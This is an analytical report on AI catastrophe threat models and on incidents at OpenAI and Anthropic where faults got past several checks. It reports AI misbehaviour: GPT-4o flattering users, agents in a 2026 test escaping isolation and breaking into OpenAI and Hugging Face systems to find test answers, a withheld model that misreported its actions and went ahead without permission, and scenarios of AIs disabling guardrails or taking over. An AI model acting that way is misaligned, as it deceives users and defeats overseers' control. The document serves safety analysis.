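More recently, Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, finds that most discussion of human extinction from AI is too vague, and also wants clear, step-by-step causal pathways from today's systems to the harm. For each of six risks, Chin names a hazard, an event and a consequence, and connects them in a flowchart. In the biological weapons example, a company releases an AI tool for biological design, and an attacker uses it to design, produce and spread a disease. The flowchart helps show where somebody could intervene, by limiting the tool or preparing for a pandemic.

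The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI uses similar language. As Chin quotes it, the Code describes risk modelling as "specifying pathways through which a systemic risk stemming from a model might materialise". Such a pathway could include unrelated failures, as a fault tree can. The Code also avoids the term "threat modelling" because it has a specific meaning in cybersecurity. Chin adds that the term suggests an attacker, and some AI risks don't have one. The full-disk accident would be an example.

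Chin gives no probabilities and acknowledges that each flowchart shows only one scenario. The paper also separates linear risks from non-linear ones, in which small failures interact unexpectedly, and recommends different methods for analysing the non-linear ones. It classes sudden loss of control as linear and gradual loss of control as non-linear. Yet its flowchart for gradual loss of control is a chain in which AI takes over people's work, they lose their incomes, and they can no longer afford what they need to survive.

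The paper also classes conflict between countries racing to develop AI as non-linear, but treats it differently, describing the tension between the countries and saying that any event could trigger a war. An assessor could treat the blackout the same way, by assuming that the monitor is down and leaving open whether a full disk or something else caused it.

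## AI threat models in which many harms combine

AI 2027 and Carlsmith's report both centre on one danger, an AI that seeks power. Some other threat models describe catastrophes that have no single cause, in which many things go wrong at about the same time. Of the published accounts of AI risk, these are the most likely to include coincident independent failures.

### Hobbhahn's powder keg

In *Catastrophe through Chaos*, Hobbhahn (2025) describes his median scenario for an AI catastrophe, not his median scenario for the future as a whole. He works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research but wrote the piece in a personal capacity.

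The scenario requires both the difficulty of controlling AI and the pace of progress to fall in a middle range. In it, developers can make powerful AI behave well enough to be extremely useful, but they don't know how to make superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, behave well. The transition from powerful AI to superintelligence takes six months to three years, so people still have influence but are under intense pressure. At least three companies are within six months of each other, and none will stop voluntarily. AI systems regularly make mistakes, some fatal, and sometimes try to switch off their guardrails. The benefits still seem to outweigh the harm, so people keep using the systems.

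Five dangers then become serious at about the same time: a war between countries, large-scale misuse such as an engineered pandemic, a power grab by a company, a power grab by a country, and an AI that nobody controls. Hobbhahn calls this a powder keg. Any one of these events would be enough for a catastrophe, so the scenario doesn't require them to happen together.

Suppose that under this pressure each of the five dangers independently has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Eliminating one danger would reduce this only to 59%. Easing the pressure until each danger had a 1% chance would reduce it to about 5%.

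These invented figures help explain why Hobbhahn calls his own scenario "unsatisfying". He would prefer one component that mattered much more than the others, because then he could work backwards from it and concentrate on a few problems. Instead, he can't predict which part of the powder keg will explode first, and he has no good answer when people ask exactly how AI goes wrong.

This is only one modeller's account of why a story with a clear cause appeals to him. He says such a story would be easier to work on, which doesn't mean he finds it more probable. He chose the messier scenario anyway, so he seems to have resisted any bias this preference might have caused. Other modellers may have given in to the same preference without mentioning it, and one post isn't enough to tell how many.

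The dangers in the post grow together because AI quickly becomes more capable and racing leads companies, governments and armed forces to accept more risk, so they aren't a coincidence, despite the post's title. Some weaknesses do have separate causes. For example, debates about AI get sidetracked into older arguments about regulation and innovation, and nobody is sure how companies and the military should divide responsibility. But these weaknesses are lasting, so their overlap isn't a brief accident of timing. Chance may matter more in the starting conditions. Nothing obvious connects the difficulty of controlling superintelligence with the speed of progress, yet the scenario needs both to fall within a middle range.

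One reader objected that the scenario assumes no accident will shock people into acting, and thought dozens of deaths in a single incident would. Hobbhahn replied that even severe loss of life would seem small compared with the benefits of AI at the time. The reader answered that the public's reaction is hard to predict, since French voters have accepted the risks of nuclear power while German and Italian voters have not. Another commenter suggested that better coordination could be especially valuable because so many of the failures depend on poor coordination. Poor coordination would then be a shared cause, which is closer to the single component Hobbhahn wanted.

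### Bales's polycrisis

Bales builds his threat model from three claims:

- **HARMS:** AI causes several kinds of harm, such as cyberattacks, disinformation and unemployment.
- **INTERACTION:** Together, these harms do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone.
- **CATASTROPHE:** The combined damage is large enough to cause or constitute an existential catastrophe.

He assumes that, at the start, many people and institutions share power, change is slow enough for people to respond, and there is no AI agent that pursues a goal without limit, such as the imaginary one that conquers the world to make paperclips. A polycrisis could later end any of these conditions.

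The argument for INTERACTION is that some harms make society less able to deal with others. Suppose that AI takes many people's jobs and widens inequality. More people try to join the elite, both to escape hardship and to gain power, but most fail. Some then try to overthrow the elite, with support from an alienated public, and the unrest weakens the government. If terrorists then use AI to make a biological weapon, the government will handle the outbreak less well, so the job losses will have made the attack more harmful even if the terrorists have no connection with them.

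Harms can also reinforce each other in a loop. Disinformation might damage the economy and raise unemployment, which could alienate people and make them more susceptible to disinformation. If the first round does 10 units of damage and each later round does half as much as the one before, the total approaches 20. If each later round does 90% as much, the total approaches 100. Bales is particularly concerned about loops that fade slowly or not at all.

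Bales's model comes closest to coincidence in its account of harms that use up society's resources. He gives the example of Covid, which at its peak left British hospitals with little capacity for anything else. Suppose that five unrelated kinds of crisis each keep the emergency services busy 5% of the time. Two or more would overlap on about eight days a year. If AI doubled the time that each kind lasted, there would be about 30 such days. AI would be a shared cause of the increase, but each overlap would still happen by chance. Bales's argument allows for such overlaps, although he doesn't discuss them.

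From there, Bales sees three routes to existential catastrophe. A few people or countries could gain lasting control, humans could gradually hand most decisions to AI systems that serve them badly, or an AI could take over a society too weak to resist. He concludes only that this is plausible enough to study further. He doesn't claim that a polycrisis is more likely than not, or that he has shown a need to reduce the risk. He acknowledges that harms can offset each other. For example, a dramatic accident might lead to careful regulation that prevents other harms. He sets such cases aside because he wants to describe how things could go badly wrong, so his paper can't be used to estimate how often harms make each other worse.

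### Kasirzadeh's slow collapse

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. In a decisive catastrophe, an abrupt event such as a takeover by superintelligent AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until an event, which may be fairly minor, triggers a collapse from which society can't recover.

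Her example is called "the perfect storm MISTER", an acronym for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. It is set in 2040, when fake videos and misinformation have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into household devices, and AI-powered networks of such devices attack power grids. Small laboratories use AI to develop more dangerous pathogens. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025.

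Blackouts then hit billions of people. Financial markets, already destabilized by AI manipulation, collapse. People riot, and distrust created by disinformation makes it harder to restore order. Previously minor errors in AI systems get worse in the turmoil and spread to hospitals and communications. Governments are too busy with their own crises to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

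Kasirzadeh uses "perfect storm" for problems that converge and make each other worse, while Paté-Cornell uses it for rare combinations of familiar events, which need not affect each other. Kasirzadeh's method, systems analysis, examines how parts of a system affect each other. An analyst using it could easily miss a full disk and a mislabelled entry that don't affect each other, however probable the analyst thought they were.

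The table applies the reading test to the main safeguards in the three models.

| Model | Safeguard | Why it fails | What connects it with other failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbhahn | Training and monitoring of AI | They are good enough for powerful AI but not for superintelligence | Rapid change |
| Hobbhahn | Companies' caution | Each company fears losing to a rival | Racing |
| Hobbhahn | Regulation | Politicians want AI's economic benefits, and few understand it | Racing, with some separate reasons |
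| Bales | Government action | Unrest and repeated crises weaken the state | Harms reinforce each other |
| Bales | Public debate | People believe falsehoods and distrust reliable sources | Disinformation and rapid change |
| Bales | Pressure from elites | Wealth protects them from the harm | Inequality |
| Kasirzadeh | Restoring order after the blackouts | People no longer trust institutions | Earlier manipulation and surveillance |
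| Kasirzadeh | International cooperation | Every country has its own crisis | Harms reinforce each other |

None of the three models relies on a single cause, but all of them still have causal connections between the harms. They could easily include a blackout in which job cuts have exhausted the engineer and a flood of fake alerts has taught everyone to ignore the monitor, but they would still leave out the full-disk accident.

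Published critics don't ask for it either. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that her model is too complex and unpredictable to help anyone assess or reduce risk. She replies that the complexity is an advantage because it makes the model more realistic, and that computer simulations could refine the model. This only partly answers the objection, since a realistic model can still be useless for prediction. Vredenburgh, in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, uses Kasirzadeh's distinction to criticise Cappelen and colleagues' model of four protective layers, and wants that model to cover a wider range of causal mechanisms. This would add connected routes to disaster rather than unconnected ones.

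### A 2026 model with separate failures

A more recent threat model comes closer to the full-disk accident. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe a sequence of barriers that could fail before an existential catastrophe, and state that one failure need not cause the next. The reasons they give are often separate:

- **Alignment:** designers leave something important out of the AI's objective.
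- **Evaluation:** testers check the parts of a system separately and miss what they can do together.
- **Containment:** operators give the AI broad access because it is convenient.
- **Governance:** several organisations share responsibility, and enforcement is weak.
- **Intervention:** warnings don't reach anyone who can act in time.
- **Recovery:** too little survives for people to rebuild.

A race could explain several of these failures, but nothing in the list requires one, so the sequence could describe a much larger version of the full-disk accident. Sienicki and Sienicki also mention disturbances that would be manageable separately but do more damage when they coincide, though they don't claim that this is more likely than other routes. But they explain why several safeguards might fail together by pointing to shared infrastructure, institutions and models. They allow for unrelated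 failures but don't work through an example or estimate a probability.

They do show why overlaps matter even for estimating average damage. If damages add up, the expected total is the same whether or not the harms are independent. Two harms that each have a 10% chance of costing $100 billion have an expected cost of $20 billion either way. But suppose both together cost $500 billion instead of $200 billion, because they overwhelm the response. The expected cost rises to $23 billion if the harms are independent and to $50 billion if a shared cause makes them always occur together. Chance overlap therefore adds $3 billion that nobody would find by studying each harm alone, and the shared cause adds $30 billion.

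*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) also looks beyond simple chains of events. It applies the safety-engineering view that accidents arise from a combination of contributing factors and can happen even when every component works as specified. The reading test would miss accidents in which no component fails, because it lists only safeguards that fail. But these accidents result from interactions between components, so they aren't coincidences of unrelated faults.

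*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) compares AI development with the events that led to the Challenger disaster, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. They argue that AI companies face the same organisational pressures and could comply fully with their safety processes and still cause a catastrophe. This supports the opposing view, because gradual drift within one organisation could explain many faults that seem unrelated.

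### Bias or a reasonable choice

AI researchers are familiar with the idea that failures can coincide. Dung and Mai discuss the influential Swiss cheese model, in which each protection is a slice with holes, and an accident normally happens only when the holes line up. The model doesn't specify whether they line up by chance. So if threat modellers leave out unrelated failures, it probably isn't because they are unaware that such failures can coincide.

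Analysts may leave out coincident failures because such failures offer few useful places to intervene. Jackson and colleagues note that building a threat model helps people find bottlenecks, even before anyone adds numbers. Ending the launch race would protect all four safeguards in the blackout example, whereas clearing the full disk would prevent that accident but not the many other coincidences in which the monitor fails for a different reason. An analyst could write stories about particular coincidences for years and still cover only a negligible share of them.

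But although coincidences offer little to someone looking for a story, a company can prevent a particular coincidence without predicting it. As with more frequent inspections of backup parts, halving the time that each of the four safeguards is down would make it 16 times rarer for all four to be down together, whatever the faults were. The company could also make the agent wait whenever the monitor stops responding.

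These measures would help less with the launch race, because managers in a hurry could override them. The race is still by far the larger danger in the worked example.

General preparations may also be harder to fund than work on a specific danger. A commenter on Hobbhahn's post recommended emergency response teams, which could help even in a crisis nobody had predicted. The commenter had tried to set one up and recalled that funders turned down a request for roughly $200,000 to $500,000 while spending tens of millions on AI evaluations, partly because they saw little use in preparing for volatile periods. This account comes from a disappointed applicant, and the funders may have had other good reasons.

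Whether the omission does harm depends on how people use the model. Jackson and colleagues warn that a set of chosen scenarios may cover only a fraction of the total risk, so adding them up may give a lower bound. A lower bound can be enough for choosing between two remedies, but not for a company that wants to show its total risk is acceptably small, because the missing scenarios could push the total over the limit.

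According to Jackson and colleagues, most current risk models treat their parameters as independent, which is rarely justified. For example, an AI that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it evade detection, so treating those abilities as unrelated can make a successful attack look too unlikely. A preference for connected stories can't easily explain this mistake. Modellers more likely make it to save work, since a model with ten parameters has 45 pairs that might be correlated.

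Practical usefulness can't fully explain why the three models leave out unrelated failures either. Hobbhahn published a scenario that he found hard to act on, and Kasirzadeh defended hers against the charge that it couldn't be used to predict anything. If they accepted those drawbacks, they probably had another reason for the omission. They may have judged coincident failures too improbable to matter, which would often be correct for strong safeguards, or they may not have thought of them while tracing how one harm leads to another. Bales explains why he sets aside interactions that reduce harm, but none of the three writers explains leaving out coincidences.

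## Faults that passed several checks at OpenAI and Anthropic

AI companies have already had some failures smaller than the catastrophes in threat models, and in a few cases the company has published which checks missed the fault and why. These cases show whether real checks fail for a shared reason, as in the launch race, or for separate reasons, as in the full-disk accident.

### GPT-4o's flattery

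On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By 27 April, OpenAI could see the problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring an earlier version the next day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that developers often test many small changes separately and then combine them in one model. The update it describes combined changes to how the model used feedback, memory and recent data, among others, and each had looked beneficial by itself. One change added a reward signal (a score that training pushes the model to raise) based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together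 weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy under control. Memory made the problem worse in some cases, but OpenAI has no evidence that it does so generally.

The model generally did well in offline evaluations, which test a model before users see it, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but that work wasn't yet part of the release process. The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly tested for harm by malicious users. In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small number of users and compares the results, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off.

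OpenAI had to choose between the good results and the testers' impressions, and it released the update. OpenAI says the hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), the reporters of *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss that problem. If the employees are right, one check did catch the fault, and the people making the decision overruled it.

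| Fault or missed check | Group | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training rewards users' approval | Shared cause | The A/B test relied on approval too |
| Changes to memory and recent data may add to the problem | Unclear | They had separate purposes, but OpenAI released them together and their effect is uncertain |
| No launch evaluation tracks sycophancy | Shared cause | OpenAI didn't yet treat a model's personality as a reason to block a launch |
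| The A/B test looks good | Shared cause | Users liked a model that training had pushed to please them |
| OpenAI releases the update despite the testers' doubts | Shared cause | The decision relied on the A/B test and the evaluations |

The A/B test shows most clearly how the cause of a fault can also make a check miss it. Training had pushed the model towards answers that users like, and the test measured whether users liked its answers, so a model that pleased people too much could score better than a sound one.

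A test for sycophancy might not have been enough either. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, sjadler (2025), who used to lead OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, thinks the company should have had one, but asks what it would have shown. OpenAI would have had to weigh even a clear warning against the A/B results. Withdrawing the update was only a partial remedy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI returned to a version from March, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had described the last couple of updates as too sycophantic.

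In 2021, a researcher described the risk of models that pursue human approval above all else. Anthropic built a sycophancy test in 2022, and OpenAI had discussed the risk in GPT-4o. A threat modeller in early 2025 could therefore have imagined most of this sequence, in which a company trains a model to win approval, measures its success by approval and overrules the few people who object. The story is coherent, and each step makes the next more likely. The possible contribution of memory and recent data would have been much harder to guess.

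### Three bugs in Claude

In August and September 2025, three bugs in the systems that run Anthropic's Claude models made some of the models' answers worse. The table uses the dates and figures in Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*.

| Bug | Began | What went wrong | Requests affected | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | 5 August | Some requests to the Sonnet 4 model went to servers set up for much longer texts | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first; 16% in the worst hour | From 4 September |
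| Corrupted output | 25 August | A wrong setting sometimes made very unlikely words likely, such as Thai words in an English answer | No figure given | 2 September |
| Word selection | 25 or 26 August | A compiler fault sometimes removed the likeliest next word from consideration | No figure given | 4 to 12 September |

On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made the routing bug affect more requests. About 30% of people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. A user's later messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some people had a much worse experience than you would expect from the overall percentages.

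The word-selection bug was a latent failure that a repair exposed. In December 2024 engineers noticed that the system occasionally dropped the most likely next word and added a workaround. The following August they removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause. But the workaround had also been masking a different fault, in a shortcut for finding the most likely words. That fault appeared intermittently, depending on irrelevant details, including whether the engineers' debugging tools were switched on.

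Anthropic's usual checks include benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks by engineers and a release to a small group first. The evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Their results were also noisy, which made a real decline hard to see. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

| Fault or missed check | Group | Reason |
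|---|---|---|
| The three bugs occur | Unrelated | They come from request routing, a server setting and a compiler |
| The evaluations miss all three | Shared cause | The results are noisy and Claude hides isolated mistakes by recovering from them |
| Spot checks and the small first release don't stop the bugs | Unclear | Anthropic doesn't explain why each one failed |
| Engineers can't read many of the affected conversations | Shared cause | The same privacy rules slow the diagnosis of every bug |
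| Users' complaints don't reveal what is wrong | Unrelated | Three separate bugs produce a confusing mixture of symptoms |

Each bug could harm users without the other two, so in a fault tree they would sit under an OR gate. Their overlap still weakened the last safeguard, users' complaints. All three were active from about 26 August to 2 September and caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints looked like random variation in quality. When complaints increased sharply on 29 August, Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with that day's routing change. Unrelated faults can therefore make one another harder to find.

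An overlap like this isn't very surprising at a company that changes its software often. Suppose a company introduces six such bugs a year at random times, and each lasts three weeks. Two or more would be active at once on about 17 days a year, and three or more on about two days. The second and third bugs began within about a day of each other, which could be chance or the result of a busy week of releases.

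An engineer could easily have predicted that several unrelated bugs would one day overlap and confuse everyone, but predicting these particular bugs would have been nearly impossible. What happened with the workaround makes sense in hindsight, but it was one of a great many ways a repair could go wrong, and a threat modeller would have had no reason to choose it in advance.

### A forgetful programming tool

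Claude Code got worse again in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes. On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning to shorten users' waits, and it reversed this on 7 April. On 26 March it released a change meant to delete old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn, so Claude kept losing the reasoning behind its earlier actions. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April. On 16 April it instructed Claude to write shorter messages, then withdrew the instruction four days later after one evaluation in a broader set showed a 3% drop.

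The deletion bug is the most useful of these for studying safeguards because it got past so many of them.

| Missed check | Group | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Code reviews by people and by AI | Unclear | The reviewers may not have seen enough of the surrounding code |
| Several kinds of automated test | Shared cause, probably | The bug appeared only after a session had been idle for over an hour |
| Use by Anthropic's own staff | Shared cause, in part | The same rare condition; staff also often used a different version from the public |
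| Attempts to reproduce the bug | Unrelated | Two experiments with other purposes happened to get in the way |

The evidence about code review comes from a later trial in which the newer model Opus 4.7, with access to all the relevant code, found the bug, while Opus 4.6 did not. The rare condition resembles the hard inputs in Eckhardt and Lee's theory, which make separate checks fail together even though the checks have no contact with each other.

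The last row is the closest match to the full-disk accident. One experiment concerned message queuing. The other changed how the tool displayed Claude's reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most sessions, so engineers missed the bug even when they tested the public version. They took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. Neither experiment was related to deleting old reasoning, and a risk scenario would probably not have included either one.

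The three changes are harder to classify. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) calls them "unrelated" in the text and "overlapping" in the headline. By Anthropic's dates, the first two overlapped for 12 days, but the third began six days after the second ended. All three were meant to reduce waiting or the amount of text that Claude produced. That shared goal could explain why Anthropic made three risky changes in six weeks, but not why two experiments hid one of the bugs.

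Anthropic had promised more sensitive evaluations after the 2025 bugs, but its evaluations didn't initially reproduce these problems either. The faults were new and in a different part of the software, so weak evaluations look like a lasting shared cause at the company.

### Agents that escaped from a test

A much more serious incident happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that AI agents got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then broke into some of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were mainly trying to find answers to the test.

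| Missed safeguard | Group | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The protections used in OpenAI's public products are absent | Shared cause | OpenAI gave some internal tests fewer safeguards |
| Monitors that read the models' reasoning aren't running | Shared cause | The same gap in coverage |
| The isolated test environment has unknown security flaws | Unrelated | The flaws were already there when the agents looked for them |
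| Staff don't act fully on early warnings | Unclear | Some leaders didn't know what another team had seen, but staff also misjudged an alert |

An internal team had noticed some of the forbidden activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't understand its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that a security tool raised an alarm on 27 June, and that the staff on duty decided the test could continue. These could be separate mistakes or the result of unclear rules about who must respond and who can stop a test. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules, which suggests it considers the unclear ones at least part of the cause.

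OpenAI also estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. In a later evaluation, the setup used for ChatGPT reduced the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. So two safeguards that probably would have helped were missing for the same reason.

The agents didn't switch off the monitors or create the security flaws, so by the reading test they don't count as a shared reason for those failures. But an ordinary program that didn't try to get out might have run in the same environment for years without harm.

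In outline, this is one of the most familiar stories about AI risk, in which an AI being tested looks for a way out and finds one. A writer might well have thought of the unknown security flaw, but would have been less likely to think of something less dramatic, such as a monitor that covered other work at the company but not this test.

### What hindsight does to the accounts

People wrote all these accounts after they knew what had gone wrong. *Hindsight bias* describes an experiment in which Fischhoff and Beyth gave students an account of a conflict between the British and the Gurkhas in 1814. Some were told which of four possible outcomes had occurred, and each group was told a different one. When asked what they would have predicted, each group rated the outcome it had been told as substantially more likely than the other groups did. Anyone who reads that OpenAI ignored its testers may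 likewise find the result more predictable than it was, which weakens the judgement that someone could have written the GPT-4o story in advance. The tests and warnings from 2021 and 2022 are better evidence because they came before the event.

Trained investigators may have the same problem. In *Investigators are human too*, people judging patient safety incidents rated them as fairly avoidable, about 4 out of 5, however bad the outcome was. The study suggests hindsight as a possible reason, although the incidents may have been avoidable. According to *Complexity in simulation-based education*, safety experts often complain that hindsight bias makes it harder for accident investigators to acknowledge complexity. An investigation report could therefore present several independent failures as a single causal chain.

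Explanations of the GPT-4o update moved from one cause to several, then back to one. On 29 April OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, in a statement quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). Three days later the company described several changes that may have acted together. Willison (2025), in *2nd May 2025*, had found the first explanation "relatively thin" and welcomed the second. But in November Hill and Valentino-DeVries again named a single cause, the weight that training gave to conversations users had liked. That may well have been the most important cause, but naming it alone makes the simplest story and leaves out the possible effects of memory and recent data.

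Companies can also have a reason to prefer coincidence as an explanation. Some users might suspect Anthropic of making Claude worse on purpose to save money, which both of its reports deny, and three unrelated bugs are less embarrassing than such a policy. For the 2025 bugs, at least some evidence of multiple causes predates the final report. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a public log that the company updated as it worked, already referred to more than one root cause on 12 September, five days before Anthropic announced the full account.

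### The checks that worked

These cases are a small and unusual sample. Users noticed the problems with GPT-4o and Claude, and the agents' escape affected another company. The sample excludes faults that nobody noticed. If unrelated faults hide one another, as the Claude bugs did, some of the missing cases may be coincidences.

The accounts also leave out the faults that the checks caught. In September 2026, OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to the company, quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) reports that the model wasn't always honest about what it had done and sometimes went ahead without permission. The checks may have caught thousands of smaller faults, such as bugs that a reviewer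 quickly notices.

Without that count, nobody can work out how often the checks fail together. Even with it, the cause could remain uncertain. Suppose that a company's programmers introduce 200 serious faults a year and one of them gets past all five checks. Five independent checks that each miss 35% of faults would produce about that result, since 0.35⁵ is about 1 in 190. So would five checks that all miss the same one fault in 200 and catch the rest. To tell these apart, the company would have to run every check on every fault, even those an earlier check had caught, and record which faults each check missed.
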